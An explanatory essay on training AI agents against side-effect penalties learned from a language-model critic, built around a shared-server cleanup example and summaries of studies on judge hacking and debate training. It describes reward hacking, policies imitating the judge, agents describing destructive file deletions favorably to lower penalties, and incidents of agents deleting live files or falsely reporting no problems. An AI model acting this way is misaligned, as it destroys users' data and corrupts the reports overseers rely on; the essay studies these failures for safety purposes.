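# Agents trained against side-effect penalties learned from an AI critic

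## How an AI critic's judgments become a penalty on side effects

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that takes actions, by having it attempt a task many times. Each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its learned rule for choosing actions, so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The reward usually covers only the task, so an agent can earn the maximum reward while causing side effects, which are harmful changes to its surroundings that the task did not call for.

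One proposed remedy uses a language model as a critic, which reads a record of what the agent did and judges whether it did harm. Developers then train a smaller model to predict those judgments and subtract its output from the agent's reward, so that the agent scores lower when it does harm. But training will also favor any harm the penalty misses. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent against exactly this kind of penalty. The closest evidence comes from agents trained on AI feedback about usefulness and from language models trained against AI judges of answers or of cheating, so applying it to side effects is an inference.

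### An agent that frees disk space

Suppose a company gives an agent an account on a server that twenty people share. The disk is nearly full, and the agent's task is to free 50 gigabytes. The agent can free 20 by deleting its own cache, a store of temporary files that programs can rebuild. It can free all 50 by deleting other people's files, and it would earn more for doing so if its reward depends only on the number of gigabytes freed.

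Accidents of roughly this kind have happened. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a developer who wanted a script to clear junk his AI agents had left in a temporary folder. While testing the script's safeguards, the agent deleted his home directory and left the junk in place, because the test and its clean-up step shared a variable name. He recovered most of the data. Nobody had trained the agent to evade a penalty, but the episode shows that a routine clean-up job can easily lead to a serious loss.

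### Why designers cannot list the harms

Designers can write penalties into the reward only for harms they foresee, such as minus ten points for deleting a colleague's file. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, call it "practically impossible" to identify all side effects during design, because agents end up working in such varied settings. In their example, a robot pushes a box to a goal as quickly as possible. Its designers model the box and the time each push takes but leave out a rug, which has nothing to do with moving boxes, and the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it.

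In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) treat the chance of a side effect as depending on both the environment and the agent's actions, and the right penalty as depending on what the user will tolerate. A fuller model of the room would therefore not be enough to set the penalty. If avoiding the rug makes the job take ten times as long, the user may prefer some dirt. Old files on the server may be junk for one person but the only copy of three years of measurements for another.

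Developers can train against a harm once they have seen it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card (a developer's safety report on a model) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits in the middle of a job. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. This training addressed one kind of harm, but a later card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, reports that this model tends more than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the card also warns that the model could treat actions as permitted unless someone has explicitly prohibited them. A list of prohibitions is a poor defense against that habit, since the model would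 treat anything missing from the list as allowed.

### Learning the penalty from people

An agent may be able to learn a side-effect penalty that nobody can write down in advance. Saisubramanian and colleagues do this in three steps. First, the agent collects feedback about side effects. Next, a model fitted to that feedback predicts the penalty in situations the feedback doesn't cover. The agent then plans again using the predicted penalty.

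The study compared several formats of feedback. In the approval format, the agent picks a situation and an action at random and asks a human whether they approve of the action in that situation. Approved actions get a penalty of zero, and disapproved actions get a fixed penalty *k*. A strict human disapproves of every action that causes a side effect, while a lenient human disapproves only of actions that cause severe side effects. In the corrections format, the human watches the agent carry out the task and steps in with an acceptable action when the agent does something wrong.

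In two simulated domains, box pushing and driving past puddles, strict approval reduced side effects significantly after 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because the feedback contained no information about mild harms. But when every route to the goal did some damage, strict approval led to the same penalty for mild and severe damage alike, so the agent had no reason to choose the milder option.

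*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a method closer to the one discussed here. The method trains a classifier on human labels, turns its three classes (no side effect, mild, severe) into penalties of 0, 5 and 10, and combines these with the task reward using fixed weights. Learning from approval took more samples than learning from corrections, but corrections require a human to watch constantly. In a simulated city where some damage was unavoidable, accounting for side effects raised the average cost of reaching the goal from 36, for a robot that ignored them, to 51, for a robot with perfect knowledge of the penalties.

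Simulated humans gave the approvals and corrections in both papers, except in an Atari game for which Anand and Saisubramanian used recordings of real people. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that any feedback the agent receives is accurate. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein note that real human feedback is often expensive, and an agent that practices on thousands of jobs would need a lot of it. Replacing the human with a language model, which can read records all day, solves the cost problem, but the feedback can no longer be assumed to be accurate.

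### The training pipeline

With an AI critic, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The developers let the current policy work through many disk-cleaning jobs and keep the runs, including those that went badly.
2. They turn each run into a record for the critic. The record may be a log of commands, a caption for each step, the agent's own closing report, or some mixture.
3. They ask the critic whether the agent did harm, and store its answer as a yes or no or as a severity score.
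4. They train a smaller model to predict the critic's answer from the record. Training a small model to reproduce a large one's outputs is called distillation, and the result here is the distilled penalty.
5. They train the agent on a reward that combines the task with the penalty:

R = R_task − λ · P

R_task is the reward for the task, P is the output of the distilled penalty, and the penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. Developers can also repeat the cycle. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook that covers the same method with human feedback, describes refining the reward model with new feedback on the updated model's responses.

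As an invented example of how λ works, suppose the task reward is the share of the 50 gigabytes that the agent frees, and P ranges from 0 (harmless) to 1 (certainly harmful).

| What the agent does | R_task | P | R at λ = 0.5 | R at λ = 1 | R at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears its own cache | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| Deletes colleagues' files | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −8.0 |
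| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.5, deleting colleagues' files earns the highest reward, even though it is penalized as harmful. With a weight of 1, clearing the cache does. With a weight of 10, the small penalty on any deletion is enough to make doing nothing the highest-scoring option. A text model in *RLNVR* (2025) had a problem similar to this last case. Its combined penalties for repetition, echoing and other faults outweighed positive rewards that were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model went back to echoing its prompts, and its developers had to cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent.

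Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the two goals instead of combining them in a weighted sum. Their agent first finds out how well it can do the task, then reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more than a set amount of task reward, called the slack. They prefer this partly because time spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug come in different units, so any exchange rate between them, such as λ, needs tuning.

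### Two systems that distilled a language model's judgments

The distillation step is needed because calling a large model to judge everything an agent does costs too much. Researchers have built and tested this step, but with critics that judged progress on the task rather than side effects.

In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 read 20-step stretches of an agent's runs, with observations converted to text, and list the steps that helped complete the instruction. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on those labels. The agent then imitated the steps this model classified as helpful, so the feedback determined which steps to copy and did not add a penalty to a reward. The share of tasks completed rose modestly on three benchmarks, for instance from 62.6 to 64.1 percent in a simulated kitchen. The kitchen completion rate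 reached 74.6 percent after a round of imitation in the kitchens used for testing.

The paper also measures how well the small model reproduced GPT-4's labels, using an F1 score from 0 to 100 that is high only if the small model finds most of the steps GPT-4 approved and adds few of its own. The score was 93.2 in the kitchen, 83.7 on text-based science experiments and 43.9 on navigation through street photographs, so how closely a distilled model follows its critic can vary widely between environments. Task completion still rose on the navigation benchmark, from 57.5 to 59.7 percent. Labeling errors may do less harm in imitation, since a wrongly approved step is only one of many examples to copy. When an agent is optimized against a reward over many updates, the same errors have more chances to affect its behavior.

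ONI, the system in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), is closer to the pipeline because its distilled model, a classifier, is used in the reward. The agent plays NetHack, a dungeon game that describes many events in short text messages. A language model labels these messages "helpful" or "unhelpful", and the classifier learns to predict the labels while the agent trains. The agent's reward is the task reward plus β times the classifier's output, with β at 0.1 or 0.4 depending on the task. The formula above differs only in that it subtracts the classifier's term and uses the label "harmful" instead of "helpful".

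ONI also relies heavily on its distilled model, a classifier trained on the language model's labels. The language model labeled about 810,000 captions over two billion steps of play, often no more than 0.04 percent of what the agent observed. When Zheng and colleagues kept only one label in a hundred, the version with the classifier performed about as well as before, while a version that only looked up stored labels got much worse. The method is practical because the classifier generalizes from so few labels, but this also means that nearly every score the agent trained on came from a prediction the language model never checked.

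Both systems learned what is useful. A critic can judge whether a step is helpful by checking it against the instruction. Harm largely concerns what the instruction leaves out, so a critic of side effects has to supply most of the standard itself. This is a reason to expect judgments of harm to be harder to distill than judgments of usefulness, though neither experiment tested it.

### Three gaps between the harm and the penalty

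The penalty that training subtracts from the agent's reward is an indirect measure of the damage on the disk, and errors can enter at three places.

Even with a complete record of a run, the critic can misjudge whether the agent caused harm. It may miss a harm, such as the deletion of a folder with a dull name but irreplaceable contents, or raise a false alarm by penalizing the agent for clearing its own cache. In experiments by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the learned penalty did not cover harms that a lenient human judge had tolerated, so the agent had no reason to avoid them.

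The low F1 score on street navigation directly measures the gap between the distilled penalty and the critic. Such a gap can also arise because the small penalty model lacks an input it needs. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed floor surface type from their penalty model's features, the robot got worse at avoiding the rug because the remaining features could not distinguish rug from bare floor. A distilled penalty that received file sizes but not file owners would presumably fail on the server in the same way.

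The critic judges a description of what the agent did, and that description can be wrong or incomplete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites an agent that reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. A log can also mislead without containing a false statement. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a case from a developer's Reddit post in which a coding agent was cleaning out a test folder that contained links to live files elsewhere. The agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files along with about 7,300 that it was supposed to remove. It reported its mistake at once, but a record that contained only the command to clean the test folder would have looked like routine work, and even a perfect judge of such records would have passed it.

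Some of these gaps are easier for a developer to measure than others. A developer can compare the distilled penalty with the critic by sending the critic more records. Comparing the critic's judgments with the true harm requires someone who knows what the files were worth. Finding events that the record omits requires another source of information, such as a copy of the disk from before the run.

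### Why training magnifies small errors

Suppose a developer uses the critic only to grade a finished agent. If the critic passes one harmful run in a hundred, the grade will be slightly too high, but the agent's behavior won't change. Training, by contrast, uses the critic's grades to change the agent's behavior.

In the server example with λ at 1, suppose the agent sometimes deletes colleagues' files in a way that does the same harm as before but that the distilled penalty scores at 0.1 instead of 0.9. That run now earns a reward of 0.9, against 0.35 for clearing the cache. GRPO, a common training method, samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If seven runs out of eight clear the cache and one makes the mis-scored deletion, the average is about 0.42, and only the harmful run is above it. The update therefore makes the deletion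 more likely in the next round and clearing the cache less likely, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Raising λ doesn't help here. The mis-scored deletion earns more than clearing the cache at every weight below 12, and clearing the cache earns less than doing nothing at any weight above 8. So no weight makes the agent do the job properly. Training can reinforce a mis-scored behavior when the same error recurs each time the agent repeats it. If the penalty instead gave this deletion a low score on some days and a high score on others, the scores would tend to average out over many samples.

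A measurement of the critic's accuracy from before training can become outdated, because it describes how well the critic judged the starting policy's runs, and training changes which runs occur. Past some point, a lower penalty may no longer mean less harm, which researchers call overoptimization.

Developers do restrain how far a policy moves, at first for practical reasons. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update raises the probability of a response in proportion to its reward. *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that a large update based on a noisy estimate can destroy the model, and describes methods that improve it in small steps, each staying near the version that generated the responses. Small steps can still add up to a long journey. Many developers therefore also measure the distance from the policy that training began with, using the KL divergence:

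D = Σ p_new(x) · ln( p_new(x) / p_old(x) )

The sum runs over everything the policy might do, and D is zero when the two policies behave identically. Suppose the starting policy commits the mis-scored deletion in 1 percent of runs, and we compare policies only on whether a run includes it. D is then about 0.004 for a policy that commits the deletion in 2 percent of runs and about 4.6 for one that commits it in every run. If a developer penalizes the agent for this distance, the larger shift incurs a large penalty and the smaller one almost none. Useful changes are penalized too, because the formula doesn't measure harm.

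### Three views on what to do

One view is that the critic should be improved. If the agent benefits from the mis-scored deletion because the critic made a mistake, then a more capable critic, with better instructions and a fuller record of the run, would leave fewer such mistakes for training to find. Whether this works depends on how quickly the mistakes become rare compared with how hard the agent's training searches for them.

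People who favor limiting the optimization expect any critic to keep making some mistakes. They would stop training early, keep the policy close to its starting point, or use the critic's flags to remove bad runs from the training data instead of changing the reward. Their argument depends on the agent learning most of what is good in the penalty before it learns to exploit its flaws.

Others would rely on checks outside the critic's judgment, such as permissions that stop the agent from deleting files it does not own, backups, and a comparison of the disk before and after. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's environment shaping, an early, related approach, the user moves the rug so that the robot never has to learn about it. Such checks do not depend on whether the agent persuades the critic, but somebody has to think of them beforehand, so they do not solve the problem of unforeseen harms,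 which the critic was meant to solve.

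## The case for a stronger critic

One argument for a stronger critic is that language models already contain a lot of information about what people mind. Their training text includes office rules for shared storage and complaints about lost files, so a developer doesn't have to write down that a colleague's measurements matter more than a cache. A designer who forgot the rug could have asked a language model what a robot might damage while pushing a box across a room.

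Language models are also fast enough to read everything an agent does. In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton call fast human judgments "hopelessly impractical" when one attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better.

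Many of the errors that training exploits also look like ones a better critic would avoid. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes a model that was learning grade-school mathematics from an AI judge. The model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the answer, although a judge that did the addition would have rejected it.

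### Eight judges, two policies

Wang's study measures how much a better judge helps. The two policies were small Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A judge read the problem and the proposed solution without the reference answer, and the policy's reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "yes, correct". Wang ran the training two to four times for each of 12 policy-judge pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction.

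Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept before training starts. Wang therefore measured how much of the remaining room for error the policy went on to exploit. For each pair, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80 percent of the starting policy's correct answers, kept it fixed, and calculated the "fooled fraction":

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at a given point in training, and F₀ is that share at the start. h is 0 when the judge is doing no worse than at the start and 1 when it accepts every wrong answer. The largest Qwen judge accepted 16 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and about 47 percent at the end, so h is roughly 0.31 / 0.84, or 0.37. An accepted wrong answer corresponds to a harm that the critic misses.

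The table gives Wang's results for the smaller policy, which solved 33 percent of 200 test problems before this training. AUC, measured at the start, is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The later acceptance rates and fooled fractions are averages over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted later | Fooled fraction | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
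|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

Wang logged the judge's acceptance rate for the policy's answers to the test problems in 11 pairs, and it rose in all 11. Accuracy on those problems did not detectably improve in any pair. The largest average gain in accuracy at any checkpoint was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error with 200 problems.

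The policies' answers during training did become more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairs, which could be mistaken for learning. Those answers were generated by choosing words with some randomness, while the test used the policy's most likely word at each step. Wang examined four of the pairs and found that the random answers had mostly moved closer to those that were already most likely under the policy. A developer who watched only the training runs would have seen the judge's approval and the accuracy rise together for a while.

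Better judges held up better. Across the 12 pairs, the correlation between a judge's AUC and its final fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95 percent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less, although the interval for the OLMo comparison reaches zero. Size alone doesn't determine the result, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. AUC is also only a rough predictor, since Qwen 3B and Llama 8B started with almost the same AUC and ended well apart. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) likewise reports that judges with similar accuracy before training differed during it, with the more capable ones holding up better.

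Even Qwen 7B, the best of the main judges, came to accept about half of the wrong answers from either policy. If a side-effect critic failed at that rate, about half of the harmful runs would go unpenalized. Of 220 accepted wrong answers that Wang and a language model read, 127 first went wrong in the plan for solving the problem, 54 in arithmetic and 28 in copying a quantity from the question. The accepted answers contained no elaborate tricks, and a judge that could solve the problems reliably would catch nearly all of these mistakes, which fits the case for a stronger critic.

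Wang also ran the same training with a reward for correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so this policy could have improved, but the judges' rewards didn't improve it. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its failure to improve under the judges may reflect the short training rather than the judges. Short training doesn't explain its collapse under the weakest judges, because it still solved about a third of the problems after 150 steps with the correct-answer reward. These controls used only two runs per policy.

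All of Wang's judges answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. A large critic that reasons about a log before judging it might do much better than Qwen 7B, but it would presumably face a more capable agent.

### The critic's quality or its lead over the agent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the post, that exploitation of an AI judge "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On this account, what matters is how much more capable the judge is than the policy, rather than the judge's own quality regardless of what it is judging. A developer would then need a more capable critic for every more capable agent, whereas a good critic could stay in use for years if only its own quality mattered.

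Wang chose two comparisons to separate these explanations. In one, the smaller policy trained against Qwen 3B, a judge about six times its size, and the larger policy trained against Qwen 7B, about five times its size. If a judge's size relative to the policy determined how quickly it was fooled, Qwen 3B should have lasted at least as long as Qwen 7B. Instead, its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for Qwen 7B. In the other comparison, the judge that was larger relative to its policy was also fooled sooner, after 19 steps compared with 37.

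These comparisons count against the lead as the main explanation, but Wang is cautious about drawing conclusions from 12 pairs. The final fooled fraction correlated at −0.30 with the judge's lead and at −0.69 with its AUC, and the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. The lead and the AUC also overlap heavily, because Wang calculates the lead from the judge's AUC and the policy's starting accuracy, which takes only two values across the two policies. For the speed of exploitation, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

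Almost all the judges were also at least as large as the policy, so the study barely tests the situation Kenton and colleagues describe. The exception was a 0.6-billion-parameter judge paired with the larger policy. It failed no sooner than a 1.5-billion-parameter judge did, but both ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so a difference between them would have been hard to detect. The small judge also came from another model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

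Kenton and colleagues studied a policy that overtakes its judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the test problems. The policy started slightly below that level, passed it quickly, peaked at 72.6 percent and then got worse while its reward kept rising. This is overoptimization in the full sense, since training on the judge's reward improved the policy before making it worse. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, the policy began exploiting it sooner. But that change lowered both the judge's quality and its ability relative to the policy, so either could explain the result.

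### Giving the critic an opponent's arguments

A developer may not have a more capable critic. Debate training is meant to improve the same judge's judgments by adding an opponent, which reads the policy's solution and argues that it is wrong. The judge reads the solution and the criticism, then votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favor the solution, the policy receives a reward of 0.75 and the opponent 0.25. One model plays both the policy and the opponent and learns from both roles, so the opponent improves along with the policy. After training, developers keep only the policy's first answer.

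*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already reported that training models to debate makes their judges more accurate. In the Gemini experiment, debate also slowed exploitation of the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate, compared with 72.6 percent without an opponent and 77.3 percent with a reward for correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The accuracy also persisted through further training. This persistence matters more than the two-point gain to a developer without an answer key, who can't tell when to stop training.

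The policy trained without an opponent learned to insert comments that imitated the judge. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30 percent complete, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The policy trained with an opponent didn't do this late in training, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

The opponent also learned to exploit the judge by using bold type, capital letters and complaints about the wording of problems. When the judge was weak, the opponent made up quotations from the solution. Without a limit on the length of its criticism, it won almost every debate in early experiments, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the opponent little room to explain a subtle error.

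For side effects, the opponent would argue that a run did harm, for example by pointing out that a deleted folder belonged to somebody else. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics and warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones where no objective answer exists. An opponent rewarded for alleging harm would also have an incentive to allege it after harmless runs, which could increase false alarms. The penalty would also be harder to distill, because the small model would have to predict verdicts that the critic reached only after hearing an argument.

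### Discounting judgments the critic is unsure of

A critic that can't be right every time might at least have less influence when it is unsure. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, build this into the reward. They ask a language model which of two successive situations is closer to the goal and train a small model to give each situation a score σ that fits the answers. The agent's reward for a step is the change in score:

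r = σ(new situation) − σ(old situation)

Suppose the language model picks the new situation in a share c of repeated queries about the same pair. For that pair alone, the best-fitting difference in score is ln(c / (1 − c)). If the answers split evenly, they cancel out, so the difference is zero and the agent gets no misleading reward for the step. If the model picks the new situation 90 percent of the time, the difference is about 2.2.

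The method still needs an accurate critic. In three simulated mazes, GPT-4 ranked 98 to 100 percent of pairs correctly, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters ranked 54 to 69 percent correctly. With one query per pair, agents trained on the Llama model's rankings failed to learn either maze with locked doors. Lin and colleagues propose querying weaker models several times about each pair.

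The study tested this idea only on progress, and applying it to harm raises two problems. The first is that a penalty of zero permits the action, whereas a progress reward of zero just gives the agent no information. In the server example, if the critic is unsure about deleting a colleague's folder and the penalty drops to zero, the deletion earns the full reward of 1.0. When the critic is unsure about harm, the system would need to get a second opinion or apply a cautious penalty instead. The second problem is that the method catches only inconsistent errors. If the critic calls the same harmful deletion harmless every time, it appears certain, and training reinforces consistent errors like this one.

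In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a small, fast model to compare pairs of answers, and they estimate its uncertainty from how far each pair lies from its training data. They keep the small model's choice on familiar pairs and send unfamiliar ones to a large judge that reasons before answering. The large judge costs less than human annotators but is too slow to assess every pair. On a hard benchmark designed to separate content from style, a leading small model chose correctly only 46.6 percent of the time, worse than guessing, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.9 percent. Sending the uncertain pairs to the large judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs.

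This arrangement would suit a distilled penalty. As training moves the agent toward new behavior, more of its runs should look unfamiliar to the small penalty model, and those runs would go to the full critic. That would help with errors in distillation, but not with harms that the full critic misjudges. The critic also could not be relied on to flag its own uncertain judgments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a weaker judge should seek guidance when it is unsure, but notes that language models report their own uncertainty unreliably.

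### Retraining the critic as the agent changes

Training changes the mistakes an agent makes, so a critic prepared for the early ones may be little use later. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), using a model that reads an agent's attempt and advises it on how to improve. In their main system, the adviser trains alongside the agent. When they kept the adviser fixed and changed nothing else, a 4-billion-parameter agent's average score over four environments fell from 77.9 to 69.5. On simulated science experiments, its score fell from 82.9 to 68.6, below the 79.1 it reached with ordinary GRPO and no adviser.

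Outdated advice can evidently do harm. But in this experiment a separate model supplied the reward, and the agent gained nothing by misleading the adviser. The result therefore shows that the mistakes shift, but not that a retrained critic would withstand an agent that benefits from its errors.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, come closer to that situation. Their policies learned counseling and story writing from reward models, which are learned scorers trained on people's preferences. Every five training steps, a large language model read 32 recent responses, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and could write a new penalty for one of them. A smaller model then checked every response against the current list. The reward had the same form as the one for side effects:

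R = R_model − λ · (number of penalties triggered)

With λ at 0.5, policies trained with the penalties ended training with higher scores on outside benchmarks than those trained without them, 3.84 against 3.39 in counseling and 60.8 against 56.0 in writing. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the counseling benchmark, but a different grader also gave the method a higher score, 4.05 against 3.59. Without the penalties, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", and about 60 percent of counseling replies opened with "Okay". "Okay" spread in the same way under the penalties until one explicitly covered it.

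That delay would do more harm with side effects, because deleted measurements may be impossible to recover, while an overused word can go uncorrected for fifty steps without hurting anybody. An agent whose critic learns this way would have to make its first mistakes where they can be undone, such as on a copy of the server.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. In each new comparison, the preferred response avoided the bad habits and the other showed at least one. The new model was about as accurate on test data as the old one (78.6 percent against 78.5), but a fresh policy still exploited it, mostly through habits that had not appeared before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that if the evaluator and the policy are updated together, they may settle on a new and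 better-hidden form of exploitation.

### Will there always be another error?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something added to the training prevents it. In every setup they tried, a policy trained directly on a language model's rewards learned to exploit that model. The retrained counseling model fits this pattern, since removing known errors left others for the policy to find. A more intelligent critic also cannot supply facts missing from the record, such as whether anyone needs a deleted folder.

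Supporters can accept these points and still defend building a stronger critic, because the number and kind of its remaining errors matter. The smaller policy in Wang's study kept its 33 percent accuracy under the best judge but fell to 2 percent under the worst. Exploitation was easy in that study partly because the judges erred so often. Even Qwen 7B accepted 16 percent of the policy's wrong answers before training began. GRPO can reinforce a harmful deletion only if some run contains it, so training has far fewer chances to reinforce the errors of a critic that misjudges only very rare behavior.

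The longer an agent trains, the more likely it is to commit a rare harm that the critic misses. Wang's policies produced 64 solutions per step, or 9,600 in 150 steps. If an agent commits a particular missed harm by chance once in a million runs, the probability that the harm appears in 9,600 runs is about 1 percent. If the rate is one in ten thousand, the probability is about 62 percent. Over ten million runs, even the one-in-a-million harm would almost certainly appear.

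## The case for limiting how hard the agent optimizes the penalty

Even if every critic makes some mistakes, the developer decides how hard the agent optimizes the penalty. People who favor a limit would cap this optimization and accept that the agent also learns less of what the penalty gets right.

### What a larger penalty weight can fix

The obvious response to a harmful agent is to raise λ. To see how far that helps, suppose the agent on the shared server has three options. It can do a careful cleanup, removing its own cache and some files their owners marked as junk, which frees 30 of the 50 gigabytes. It can free all 50 by deleting colleagues' files and describe the deletion plainly in its closing report. Or it can delete those files and describe the deletion favorably, which lowers the distilled penalty from 0.9 to 0.3, although colleagues lose the same files.

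| What the agent does | R_task | P | R at λ = 1 | R at λ = 3 | R at λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans up carefully | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Deletes colleagues' files, plain description | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.7 | −5.3 |
| Deletes colleagues' files, favorable description | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When λ is 1, the favorably described deletion scores 0.7 and the careful cleanup scores 0.5. When λ is 3, the careful cleanup scores higher, and when λ is 7, the agent scores highest by doing nothing.

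The general condition takes one line of algebra. Write T_c and P_c for the task reward and penalty of the careful run, and T_h and P_h for those of the harmful one. The careful run earns more when

λ · (P_h − P_c) > T_h − T_c

In the example, this means λ · 0.2 > 0.4, so λ must exceed 2. If the harmful run's penalty is no higher than the careful run's, the left side is zero or negative while the right side is positive, so no λ satisfies the inequality.

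λ also has an upper limit, because the careful run beats doing nothing only while λ is below T_c / P_c, which is 6 here. Any weight between 2 and 6 therefore gives the right behavior. A workable range exists only when P_h / T_h is larger than P_c / T_c, meaning that the harmful run incurs more penalty per unit of task reward than the careful run. For the deletion, that requires a penalty above about 0.17. If the agent finds a description of the deletion that scores 0.15, λ would have to be above 8 to deter the deletion and below 6 for the careful run to beat doing nothing.

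Raising λ also increases the reward an agent gains from the favorable description. The description lowers the penalty by 0.6, which adds 0.6 to the reward when λ is 1 and 3.0 when λ is 5. A heavier penalty therefore strengthens both the incentive to avoid harm and the incentive to disguise it, and only experiments can show which one an agent will follow.

### Holding the policy near its starting point

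A developer can instead limit how far training moves the policy, by subtracting η times the KL divergence from the reward. The number η sets how strongly the agent is held back. The policy that does best under this rule has a simple form:

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · exp( R(x) / η )

Each behavior's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These factors are close to one another when η is large, but as η shrinks, probability concentrates on the behavior with the highest reward.

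Suppose that the starting policy cleans up carefully in 90 percent of runs, deletes colleagues' files and says so plainly in 9 percent, and deletes them with a favorable description in 1 percent. With λ at 1, the formula gives these results:

| η | Careful | Harmful, plain description | Harmful, favorable description | All harmful runs | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% | 0 |
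| 0.5 | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 95.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.2% | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 62.2% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 1.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 4.56 |

The average reward rises with every row, but harm falls and then rises. At first the agent mostly gives up the plainly described deletions, which were common and correctly scored by the penalty. Once those are gone, the agent can raise the reward further only by describing deletions favorably. The argument for limiting optimization is that stopping near η = 0.2 gives a developer most of the penalty's benefit and little of the damage.

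Limiting optimization works here because the exploit started out rare. If the starting frequencies of the two kinds of deletion were swapped, the careful cleanup would earn less than the starting policy's average, and harm would grow from the first update. Something similar may explain why accuracy in Wang's experiments with AI judges never detectably improved before the judges' approval became misleading. Making a behavior universal requires a KL divergence of ln(1/q), where q is its starting probability, so an exploit that begins at 20 percent needs only 1.6 nats.

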